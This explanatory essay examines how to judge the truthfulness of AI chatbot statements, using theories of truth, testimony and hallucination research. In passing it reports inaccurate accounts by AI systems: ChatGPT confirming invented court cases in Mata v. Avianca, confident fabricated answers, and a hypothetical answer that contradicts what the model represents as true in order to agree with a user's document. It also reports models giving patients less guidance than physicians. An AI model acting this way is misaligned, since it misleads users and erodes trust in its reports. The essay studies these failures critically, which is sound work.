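# How to evaluate the truthfulness of claims produced by AI systems

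## What does it mean for a statement from an AI system to be true?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on such models, and people ask them about medicine, law, politics and the news. Evaluating the truthfulness of their statements means finding out whether they agree with the facts and how good the reasons are for believing them. The unit of evaluation is the claim, a single statement that can be true or false. An answer usually contains several claims, and some can be false while the rest are true.

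### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any string, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Developers train a model on a huge body of text by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty depends only on what the text contained, so a model gets the same low penalty for predicting the next word of a popular myth as for predicting the next word of a correct report.

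Developers then train the model further on people's comparisons of answers, which makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, usually by web search, and adds them to the text from which the model continues. Retrieval can supply records that the training text lacked, but it can also fail without warning. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a search may return an outdated record, an incomplete one, or a passage that only resembles the answer in wording. No stage of this process requires checking the finished sentence against the world. Some systems do run checks, but a fluent answer is not evidence that one took place.

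### Four theories of truth

From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks, as it describes in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Google's chatbot Gemini answered 12,210. According to a report on the findings by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the fact-checkers traced this number to subtracting July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526. The arithmetic is right, but the running total included 1 August, so the answer covered six months and a day. Jones and Thompson (2026), in *Channel crossings by migrants down 41% in first half of 2026*, give the Home Office figure for January to June as 11,884. The difference of 326 people is presumably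 the arrivals of 1 August.

On the correspondence theory, a claim is true if it matches the way things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) traces the modern version to G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell, around 1910, and restates it in terms of structure. A proposition (what a sentence expresses) is true when the world contains a fact with the same parts in the same arrangement. "Ramey sings" is true if there is a fact made up of Ramey and singing, and false if there is none. It is harder to say what matching means for negative or general claims, so some philosophers use a less demanding version, which draws on the logician Alfred Tarski and needs only that names refer to things and that predicates apply to them.

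On either version, Gemini's answer is true if and only if 12,210 people arrived by small boat between 1 January and 30 June. If the Home Office counted correctly, the answer is false. The theory also distinguishes the claim that 11,884 people arrived from the claim that the Home Office recorded 11,884 arrivals. The two are easy to confuse, but anyone who landed unseen arrived without being recorded.

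According to the coherence theory, a belief is true if it is part of a coherent system of beliefs. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains why coherence has to be more than consistency. Two propositions can each be consistent with a set of beliefs and still contradict each other, so if consistency were enough, both would have to be true. For example, a set of documents that never mentions the half-year total is consistent with a total of 12,210 and also with a total of 11,884. Defenders of the theory therefore require something stronger, such as entailment by the other beliefs or mutual explanatory support.

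Gemini's figure had some of that stronger support, since it follows from 14,526 and 2,316 on the unstated premise that the running total stopped on 31 July. But it no longer coheres with the set once the Home Office's half-year figure is added. The verdict therefore depends on which set of beliefs counts, and Russell objected in 1907 that coherence theorists cannot say which one does without covertly appealing to the facts. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" also coheres with some set of propositions. Coherence theorists reply that only sets people actually believe count, and nobody believes that one. This reply excludes the Austen claim, but it is less reassuring about a plausible wrong statistic, which many people might come to believe.

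Pragmatist theories tie truth to inquiry and use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) presents three founders whose views differed considerably. For Charles Sanders Peirce, truth was the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and a single comparison with the published count was enough to refute Gemini's figure of 12,210. William James called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". The standard objection is that some falsehoods are useful and some truths are useless, and Gemini's answer is an example of a useful falsehood. Someone who only wanted to know whether crossings fell from the previous year's 19,982 would compute a drop of 39% instead of 41% and correctly conclude that they fell. John Dewey preferred to speak of "warranted assertibility" and held that a claim is neither true nor false until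 inquiry has tested it. On his view, Gemini's figure was not yet false on the morning it appeared, which is hard to accept because the boats had landed weeks before.

Deflationary theories hold that there is little to explain about truth. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that calling a claim true means the same as making the claim, so "it is true that 12,210 people arrived" adds nothing to "12,210 people arrived". Later deflationists rely on a pattern from Tarski, "'φ' is true if and only if φ", and hold that its instances are all there is to the concept of truth. The word "true" is still useful because it lets people endorse many claims at once. "Everything in this answer is true" is equivalent to the conjunction of every claim in the answer, so one false claim makes it false.

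Once the Home Office figure is available, these theories mostly agree on whether 12,210 is correct, though James's looser formulas are probably an exception. They disagree about claims that nobody can check, and about how far a good fit with other statements can replace a connection to the world. Language models make the second disagreement matter in practice.

### Why a text-trained model resembles the coherence theory

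During initial training, a model's output can fit or fail to fit only other text. Of the four theories, only coherence defines truth as a relation between pieces of content. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn to produce sequences that fit the patterns of their training text. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that nothing in this objective allows them to track truth.

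The description of the objective is fair, but the conclusion seems too strong. People wrote much of the training text after looking, measuring and correcting one another, and a model can inherit the effects of those corrections. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability and distinguishes it from live answerability, in which a new discrepancy can still change the output. His best example of inheritance is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed when researchers altered that representation. But a list of Othello moves determines the position of every piece, whereas no amount of older text determines how many people will land at Dover next month. Inheritance is also limited by what the text preserves, so a model trained on dense propaganda would inherit patterns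 shaped by persuasion.

The comparison with the coherence theory is also imperfect. That theory is about the beliefs of thinkers, and training text comes from millions of people who contradict one another, so there is no single system for a statement to cohere with. The models themselves aren't strictly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities that models give to individual propositions with their conditional probabilities, and found that the two are seldom exactly coherent, though modest adjustments can usually make them so.

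Statements are consistent if they could all be true together, but some or all of them may still be false. For example, these four statements don't contradict each other, but the last two are false: the running total was 14,526; July had 2,316 arrivals; the running total stopped on 31 July; the first half-year had 12,210 arrivals. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes the general point that anyone can assess coherence without checking the facts, so reasoning that is no longer connected to reality can look the same from outside as reasoning that is. As one remedy, *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) proposes fixing some conclusively established propositions in advance and requiring every coherent set to include them. In the example, fixing the first half-year's arrivals at 11,884 would rule out 12,210. However, someone must still establish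 the fixed propositions, which requires more than coherence.

In practice, developers have mixed several notions of truth without choosing among them. InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022 as a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example. Its first training rewarded whatever was common in internet text, which is closer to consensus than to any of the four theories. OpenAI then had about 40 contractors rank its answers and told them to look for helpful, truthful and harmless ones. Helpfulness is a pragmatist standard. A contractor who marked down an answer because objects do not fall upwards was applying correspondence, but on unfamiliar topics she could only check whether the answer fitted with other things she knew. The contractors often disagreed with one another. The training combined all these judgements into a single score, from which no one could tell which standard an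 answer had met.

Later methods have added stricter checks in some areas. A developer can train a model against software tests or a proof checker, so that wrong answers count against it. Reynolds notes that this control applies only to what the checker covers, and only while the checker is running. A model that learned arithmetic this way can correctly subtract 2,316 from 14,526 even when 14,526 is the wrong total to start from.

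### Truth and verification

A claim can be true even if no one can verify it. Suppose a chatbot states that Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807. No record settles this and probably none ever will, so the claim may be true but never verified. Philosophers called verificationists disagree with this description because they hold that truth is verifiability, so a claim that could never be checked is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with their view using the example of uranium in a region of the universe too distant for anyone to inspect. Most people would say that the uranium is either there or it isn't. Tests of AI systems are generally based on the same realist view, and they leave a claim unscored when no evidence is available.

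The opposite case, a false claim that passes a check, does more damage. Gemini's 12,210 passes a check of the arithmetic. A program can pass every test in its suite and fail on an input that the suite left out. A successful check gives a reason to believe a claim, and the strength of that reason depends on whether the check could have exposed the particular error. Reynolds uses the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce this sentence using a calibrated instrument, logs and reference standards. A text-only model may produce it because numbers of that size are common in lead reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, so if the sample does contain 3.2 mg, both statements are true. But only the laboratory's method would have given a different number for a sample with a different amount of lead.

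Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that since coherence is the test of truth, truth must consist in coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this follows only if the test is infallible, and coherence is a good but fallible test. Readers and fact-checkers can therefore use coherence as a test without accepting it as the definition of truth. A figure deserves suspicion if it clashes with everything else on the subject, though it may still be wrong if it fits.

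### Accuracy, faithfulness, honesty and calibration

People who call a chatbot truthful may have any of four properties in mind.

- **Factual accuracy** is agreement between a claim and the facts, whatever the system that made it represents as true.
- **Faithfulness** is agreement between a claim and a given source text, which may itself be false.
- **Honesty** is agreement between what a system says and what it represents as true, so an honest system can be mistaken.
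- **Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Of the claims to which a calibrated system gives 80% confidence, 80% are true.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister in July 2026. Suppose that in September someone gives a chatbot a newspaper article from June and asks who the prime minister is. The answer "Keir Starmer" is faithful to the article but factually inaccurate. It is honest if the system represents Starmer as prime minister. If the system represents Burnham as prime minister but still answers "Keir Starmer", perhaps because training favoured agreement with the user's documents, the answer is dishonest, though still faithful to the article. "Andy Burnham" would be accurate but would contradict the article. Calibration can't be judged from a single answer. A system that answers "Keir Starmer" with 95% confidence can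 still be well calibrated if 95% of the claims it makes at that confidence level are true.

The example is partly invented, but TRT Haber reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, still named Starmer on 15 September. We can judge a sentence's factual accuracy and faithfulness even if, as some philosophers hold, a program never asserts anything, because the sentence's meaning in English is enough for it to be true or false. Judging the system's honesty also presupposes that something inside it counts as representing a claim as true.

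### What would settle a claim

Claims also differ in what would decide them, and a single chatbot answer about Channel crossings could contain all of the kinds below.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fact | The Channel lies between England and France. | Observation, or a sound reference work of almost any date |
| Fact that changes with time | Keir Starmer is the prime minister. | A source from the right date |
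| Fact created by an institution | The weekly asylum support rate rose to £9.95 in June 2025. | The official decision or rule |
| Prediction | Fewer people will cross in 2027 than in 2026. | The count, once 2027 is over |
| Contested interpretation | Government policy caused the fall in crossings. | Evidence and argument, which may leave experts divided |
| Value judgement | Refugee status ought to be temporary. | No observation by itself |

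Tarski's pattern works for sentences whose content stays the same on every occasion of use, but the content of many everyday sentences depends on when or where they are used. "Keir Starmer is the prime minister" was true in June 2026 and false in September, so an evaluator has to add the date before scoring it. Place can matter as much, since a claim about a rule can be true of England and false of Scotland. Full Fact found that several models stated rules that hold in one of the UK's four nations as if they held in all of them.

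Institutional facts are unusual because official texts establish them as well as report them. The government sets the asylum rate, so reading the current decision comes close to inspecting the fact itself. The half-year arrivals figure is different because the Home Office counted those people and didn't set their number. The risk with the asylum rate is relying on an old document. TRT Haber mentions answers from Gemini and Claude that gave £8.86, the rate before the change.

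Interpretations and value judgements raise the question of whether one theory of truth can cover every kind of claim. Jones and Thompson list weather, the supply of boat parts and government policy among the likely reasons for the fall in crossings, and a chatbot that names one of them as the cause is claiming more than the count of crossings can support. Pluralism, a view developed by Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch, holds that claims about material objects may be true by correspondence, while moral claims, if they are true at all, are true in a way closer to being well supported. Philosophers have not settled the question, but an evaluator can still check the factual premises of a value judgement and whether the answer presents a disputed position as agreed.

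### What tests use in place of truth

Every test compares a claim with a stand-in for the truth, because no test has direct access to the truth itself. The stand-in may be a reference answer (one the test treats as correct), a source document, or the verdict of a judge. The judge may be a person or a grader, which is a language model that marks another model's answers. Full Fact used both reference answers and human judgement. It wrote what it calls benchmark answers to its 22 questions, and its staff then annotated the chatbots' responses by hand. Any stand-in can be wrong, and the test will then mark a true claim as false or a false one as true.

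Each stand-in also measures something slightly different from truth. Comparing a claim with a document measures faithfulness to that document, which is the same as factual accuracy only if the document is right. A judge's approval measures what convinces the judge, and a grader that shares the first model's mistakes will miss them. For the Channel figure, the natural reference answer is 11,884. Eastern Eye's *Sharp fall in Channel migrant crossings as government steps up crackdown* (2026) gives the same number, and both reports took it from the Home Office. Their agreement is good evidence that neither newsroom copied the figure wrongly, but it is no evidence that the Home Office counted everyone who landed.

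## Can the word of an AI system give us knowledge?

People know most of what they know about history, medicine or distant countries because someone told them. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony. A statement has to be more than true to give someone knowledge, because a person who chooses a belief by tossing a coin, and happens to be right, still doesn't know it. Several philosophers think that a language model's true statements are lucky in a similar way, and describe them with Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit".

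### Bullshit, soft and hard

In a 1986 essay, Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of what he believes is true in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. A student who bluffs through a seminar without having done the reading may say both true and false things, but he doesn't consider which are which when he chooses what to say. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that a bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but always tries to hide what he is up to. The student seems to be informing the class when he is only trying to look well read.

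Frankfurt's account combines indifference to truth with a pretence about the speaker's purpose. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater separated the two in a 2024 paper, also called "ChatGPT is bullshit". Soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for its truth. Hard bullshit adds an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's purpose. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, says that hard bullshit is closer to what Frankfurt meant, at least some of the time.

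The three philosophers argue that truth plays no part in predicting the next word, so a model's output is soft bullshit even when it is correct. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, which requires intentions. They argue that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit if a system can have intentions because of the purpose its designers gave it, since its designers built it to sound as if it cared about the truth. They also reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system tries to perceive the world and sometimes fails. The chatbots of 2023 kept making mistakes after developers connected them to search engines and the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha, whereas anyone who accepts that picture would expect better inputs to fix the problem.

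The soft sense of "bullshit" is open to an objection. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shh" without any regard for truth, but nobody calls that bullshit, because the wind isn't saying anything. If a language model has no mind, perhaps it isn't saying anything either. A more careful version of the charge avoids this problem by relying on the system's procedure rather than the speaker's attitude. On this version, a system bullshits mindlessly when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. This excludes the wind, which nobody designed to answer questions, and fiction, since a user who requests a story isn't looking for facts.

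### What checking changes

A fault in a procedure can be repaired. For example, software can check a draft against reference texts before the user sees it, or recognise a factual question early and pass it to a search engine or a calculator. ChatGPT's replies to one odd prompt in late 2023 suggest what the effect of a repair might look like. In October, when asked to describe how the former prime minister John Major fell into a pond, ChatGPT told a story set at a garden party in 1992, with details such as a hidden edge and a good-natured smile. In November, it replied to the same prompt that no credible source reports such an incident. OpenAI may have added a check in the meantime, but the replies alone can't show this, because a model can also learn to write disclaimers.

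A system that checks its answers can still be wrong. The procedural version does not require it to use good sources, just as a person with poor evidence can be mistaken without bullshitting. Gemini's wrong figure for Channel arrivals was probably an ordinary error rather than bullshit, if the running total behind it came from a search.

Some current systems do a good deal of checking. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that compare findings across several sources, review their own intermediate steps and change course when sources conflict. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the charge as Hicks, Humphries and Slater made it. But Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, deny that such agents seek the truth. A model may search to confirm that a citation exists only because its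 training rewarded outputs that pass such a test. This seems a weak reason to keep the charge. An accountant who checks the books only for her salary is still checking them, and what matters to her client is whether she would have found a false entry.

Retrieval alone does less. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes a test of three legal research tools that link their answers to legal sources. The versions tested hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries, and some of these responses cited a real case that did not support the point. Training a model to abstain can make its output depend to some degree on what is true, if the model declines more often when its answer would have been false. Common scoring methods have discouraged abstention by rewarding guesses.

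It therefore makes more sense to accuse particular answers of being bullshit than the technology as a whole. In *Are LLMs Natural Born Bullshitters?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Anand Vaidya instead treats bullshit as a disposition that human feedback has only reduced. Readers may find it hard to judge particular answers because an unchecked prediction can appear beside a sentence that was checked against three sources and held up, with both written in the same tone.

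### Instruments, speakers and reliable processes

When a doctor tells a patient that a mole is harmless, she intends him to believe it, and he can hold her to it later. Many philosophers think that testimony requires a speaker of this kind. According to an abstract from the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023), Elizabeth Fricker counts letters, broadcasts and even anonymous web pages as extended forms of testimony, because a human being is their original source. She considers the output of ChatGPT, like the spoken directions from a phone, to be fake testimony.

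Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that nobody can hold a machine accountable for a false output, so its "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic system and accepts responsibility for its results would meet this condition, but a developer that tells users to check everything themselves presumably would not.

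If chatbot output isn't testimony, it may still be evidence, as a thermometer reading is. We judge a thermometer only by its accuracy, not its sincerity. The comparison is inexact because a thermometer measures one quantity, while a chatbot produces sentences on any subject. Some philosophers therefore propose a separate category for beliefs that people form from statements in ordinary language that have no human speaker.

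Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed at evasive answers. In terms he takes from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker, they treat a chatbot as an informant and not merely as a source of information, such as a thermometer. He concludes that anyone who does this on most subjects needs a principled reason for stopping when a chatbot's output describes its own inner states. But a person could also become consistent by trusting chatbots less on every subject. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American court case of 2023, a lawyer whose filing cited non-existent cases treated ChatGPT as an informant by asking it whether they were real. Its reply wrongly confirmed that they were, and the court later sanctioned him, a colleague and their firm.

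Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in a 2025 paper subtitled "A philosophical defense of AI cognition". They start by taking ordinary descriptions of chatbots literally, such as that they answer questions. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, and knowing implies believing, so models have beliefs, can assert them, and can give testimony in the full sense. The literal reading of "answer" is the easiest step to resist. Vaidya suggests that words like "assert" and "know" may fit a model in a different sense, one that requires no grasp of meaning, much as a car "runs" without legs. Experiments can help settle whether anything inside a model works as a belief.

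Reliabilism makes the speaker's mind unimportant. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. Marchal and colleagues similarly hold that a system needs neither intentions nor an understanding of truth, provided that it reliably tracks the truth. An example from Jennifer Lackey, retold on the blog sotto voce, supports them. A brain injury has given a woman called Bertha a precise mismatch between what she believes and what she says. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but reliably says "deer". Her listeners seem to learn that there is a deer, although she doesn't believe it herself. The case is contrived, but it suggests that people can learn from reliable words whatever the speaker believes. It leaves open whether the listener also needs some reason to think the words reliable.

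### A model that is right 95% of the time

Suppose that a model answers 95% of all questions correctly, and a parent asks it for a child's dose of a medicine. Nobody has measured its accuracy on such questions. The overall figure sets a limit on how bad that accuracy can be. Let *s* be the share of all questions that are about children's doses. The model's errors make up 5% of all questions, and in the worst case every one of them is about a child's dose, so its accuracy on these questions, *r*, satisfies

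*r* ≥ 1 − 0.05/*s*

If half of all questions were about children's doses, a model that is right 95% of the time overall would have to answer at least 90% of those questions correctly. If a fifth were, the minimum would be 75%. If the share is one in twenty or less, which is far more realistic, the model could get every child's dose wrong and still be right 95% of the time overall.

For a reliabilist, whether the parent's belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that produced the answer is. But the same answer is a product of both "answering questions", which is 95% reliable, and "answering questions about children's doses", which might be 40% reliable. Philosophers call the problem of deciding which process counts the generality problem, and it is an old difficulty for Goldman's theory. The narrower process seems the right one here, but then whether the parent's belief is justified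 depends on a number that nobody knows. Another parent who asks about an adult's dose and reads an equally confident reply could be justified when the first is not, and neither parent would be able to tell.

People who see the output as an instrument reading have a clearer answer. A thermometer's maker states the range over which it is accurate, and a cook has no reason to trust a kitchen thermometer at −40 °C. An accuracy of 95% with no stated range doesn't establish how accurate the model is on children's doses, so the parent should wait until someone has tested it on them. This advice is sound but strict, because few users will find such a test for their own question. Sparrow's condition is easier to meet, since a pharmacist who confirms the dose accepts responsibility for it. Accepting responsibility doesn't make the dose correct, but it gives her a strong reason to look it up.

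The view that models assert and believe helps the parent least. Even if the model sincerely believes that the dose is right, and so isn't lying, it may have been just as sincere in the 5% of answers that were wrong. With a human friend, the parent would rely on knowing what she is good at, but the parent lacks that information about the model.

### The good informant

Craig (1990) explains why this information matters so much. He argued that the concept of knowledge serves people's need to pick out good informants. A good informant on a question is likely to be right about it and recognisable as likely to be right. A traveller who has just come down from a mountain pass is a good informant about the snow there, and his wet boots help to show it. If he sat among ten people who were guessing, and nothing set him apart, he would be just as likely to be right but of little use to anyone planning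 to cross.

Human speakers give many signs of this kind, such as their job, where they were standing, or a pause before an answer they aren't sure of. A language model can write equally polished sentences about a famous battle and about a court case that never happened, so polish doesn't help readers tell its good answers from its bad ones. But Karnatak and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent and confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it did not reflect accuracy.

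Imagine two systems that each give 100 answers, 95 of them correct. The first system's answers all sound the same, so the best a reader can do is give each one a 95% chance of being right. The second attaches a warning to ten answers, five of which are wrong, and its other ninety answers are all correct. The two systems are equally accurate, but only the second shows the reader which answers to check.

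High accuracy does not guarantee that a model can detect when none of the available answers is correct. Karnatak and colleagues point to MetaMedQA, a medical test that includes such questions. Models that scored well on standard medical questions did not reliably detect them.

A warning also has to make sense to its audience. Karnatak and colleagues report on AVA-AI, a system that answers questions from a fixed collection of reports, which they had studied earlier with more than 2,200 professional users. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined 40–70% of questions, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the system declined fewer than 10%, and users began to read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking.

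### Do models know things?

If the concept of knowledge exists to mark good informants, we can ask whether it applies to models. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people, about half of whom called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
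|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The numbers are small (11% of the philosophers is about six people), and the answers concern the models of 2024. Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, so they were not simply reserving knowledge for humans, though some may have been thinking of animals.

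Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues offered philosophers and computer scientists five. The most popular among philosophers, with 62% agreeing, was that knowledge comes from an act of intellectual virtue. Under this definition, a model knows something only if it is true and the model believes it purely out of a concern for truth. Anyone who accepts this definition and the charge that models produce bullshit, with no concern for truth, has to conclude that models know nothing. 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists supported defining knowledge as justified true belief.

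Whether an AI system knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Llama 3, a small model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so Llama 3 didn't know that platypuses are mammals on the strictest definition in the survey, which counts a true belief as knowledge only if it fits with everything else the believer accepts. But when asked to explain, it gave correct reasons, including that platypuses lack some typical features of mammals, and Fierro and colleagues count that as knowledge in the sense of justified true belief. It also knew in the pragmatic sense, which requires a belief to support mostly correct predictions, because most mammals don't lay eggs. A parent who asks about a dose could accept any of these verdicts and still not know whether to rely on the answer.

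### Conditions for relying on an answer

Two proposals from 2026 set out conditions for trusting a model without relying on claims about its mind. Marchal and colleagues require competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. For competence, they want agreed thresholds in each field before wide deployment, and tests of whether an agent's knowledge stays accurate as new information arrives. Falsifiability means that the agent can give the evidence for a claim and state what would overturn it. They concede that this is difficult at present, because a model's explanation may be a plausible story produced after the fact rather than a record of how it reached the answer. Virtuous behaviour includes avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs, and they judge it by conduct alone.

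Karnatak and colleagues consider a particular person facing a particular answer. They assume accuracy and add three requirements, none of which can make up for the lack of another.

- **Epistemic humility** means that the system signals the limits of its competence at the moment when someone is deciding whether to rely on it. In *Mata v. Avianca* it failed twice, first by presenting invented cases without a warning and then by confirming them.
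- **Epistemic access** means that the user can inspect and contest the basis of an answer in practice. A lawyer can quickly reject a case that doesn't exist, but a real case that fails to support the point takes careful reading, so the legal research tools fell short here even though they linked to their sources.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice** means that the system does not discount people's knowledge or their need for guidance because of who they are. In a medical test called IatroBench, models gave fuller guidance when a question appeared to come from a physician than when a patient asked about the same clinical facts.

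The requirement about injustice is the hardest to defend as a condition of knowledge. A patient who receives only a vague referral may come to harm, but has not acquired a false belief. The requirement is relevant to knowledge when a system ignores relevant evidence because of who supplied it. Karnatak and colleagues say that their framework offers principles but no scoring method, so evaluators must decide how much humility or access is enough.

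The two proposals would help the parent at different points. Marchal and colleagues would have the developer measure accuracy on children's doses before release. Karnatak and colleagues would have the answer include a warning that the dose is unconfirmed and refer the parent to an authoritative source to check the dose, such as a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box.

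## Why do AI systems state falsehoods?

An evaluator who knows how falsehoods get into an answer can tell which claims to check first. Some falsehoods arise because the training text contained no clear answer, or a wrong one. Others come from later training, from facts that have changed over time, or from the user's question.

### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers use the term "hallucinations" for plausible, confident falsehoods like these.

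The paper explains them by comparing two tasks, writing answers and sorting answers into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every possible answer a probability, and software can accept the answers above some threshold and reject the rest. The central theorem shows that a model that sorts badly must also write errors:

*g* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

- *g* is the share of the model's own answers that are errors.
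- *m* is the share of answers that the sorting gets wrong. Half of the answers in this test are valid ones, as common as they are in the kind of text the model learned from, and half are errors picked at random. The sorting accepts an answer if its probability is above 1/*E*.
- *V* is the largest number of valid answers that any question has.
- *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has.
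- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted answers and the total that they have in the kind of text it learned from.

The sorting can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid answer. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/*E* and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid answer, the model gives that answer too little probability. When δ is near zero, the missing probability stays among the rejected answers. The valid answers in that group can together hold at most *V*/*E*, since each has a probability of 1/*E* or less, so errors get the rest. The factor of 2 appears because valid answers and errors each make up half of the sorting test.

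Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are wrong. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorting rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the valid date, which makes *m* one half, and δ is zero because the sorting accepts nothing. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A date picked at random from the 365 is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

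### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that might come up next are missing from the text. A pretrained model, which has been through only the first stage of training, should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The facts that appeared once are used to estimate how many are missing, and the model may have learned them perfectly well.

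The word "about" stands for some sizeable corrections. The full formula subtracts 2/*E*, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* and δ from the share of facts seen once, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a hundred million examples and δ at zero, a 20% share gives a guaranteed minimum of about 18%. With one million examples, the minimum falls below 8%.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item in a list of film facts from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0 to about 50%. They also trained small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies. The theorem allows fewer errors when a model is miscalibrated, so they deliberately made one model overconfident by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Its hallucinations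 fell by about 40%. But in two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original version of the theorem, reviewed the paper.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that this result lets researchers estimate hallucination rates from simple counts of the training text if the model is well calibrated. Few people other than the developers can make these counts, so evaluators have to use a subject's obscurity as a rough substitute. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but exact dates, titles, figures and quotations that concern little-known people or works are suspect. When Kalai and colleagues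 asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

### Why hallucination is not inevitable

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. The birthday result also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text helps to predict them. It does not apply to a sum like 17 + 38, which a model can work out from a rule.

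Calibration matters most. If δ, the measure of miscalibration, were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the −log *p* penalty used in the first stage of training. That stage therefore tends to make δ small, which leads to errors. Later training has other goals and can make δ large again. A program that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated, as measured by δ. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point for general readers, noting that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

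The example shows only that this is possible, and its program would make a poor chatbot. In practice, hallucinations persist through later training, partly because common tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers systems with web search. A search can supply a missing birthday, but when it finds nothing, the model must still either abstain or guess.

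### Tasks that a model handles badly

AI systems sometimes give false answers even when the question contains all the information they need. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

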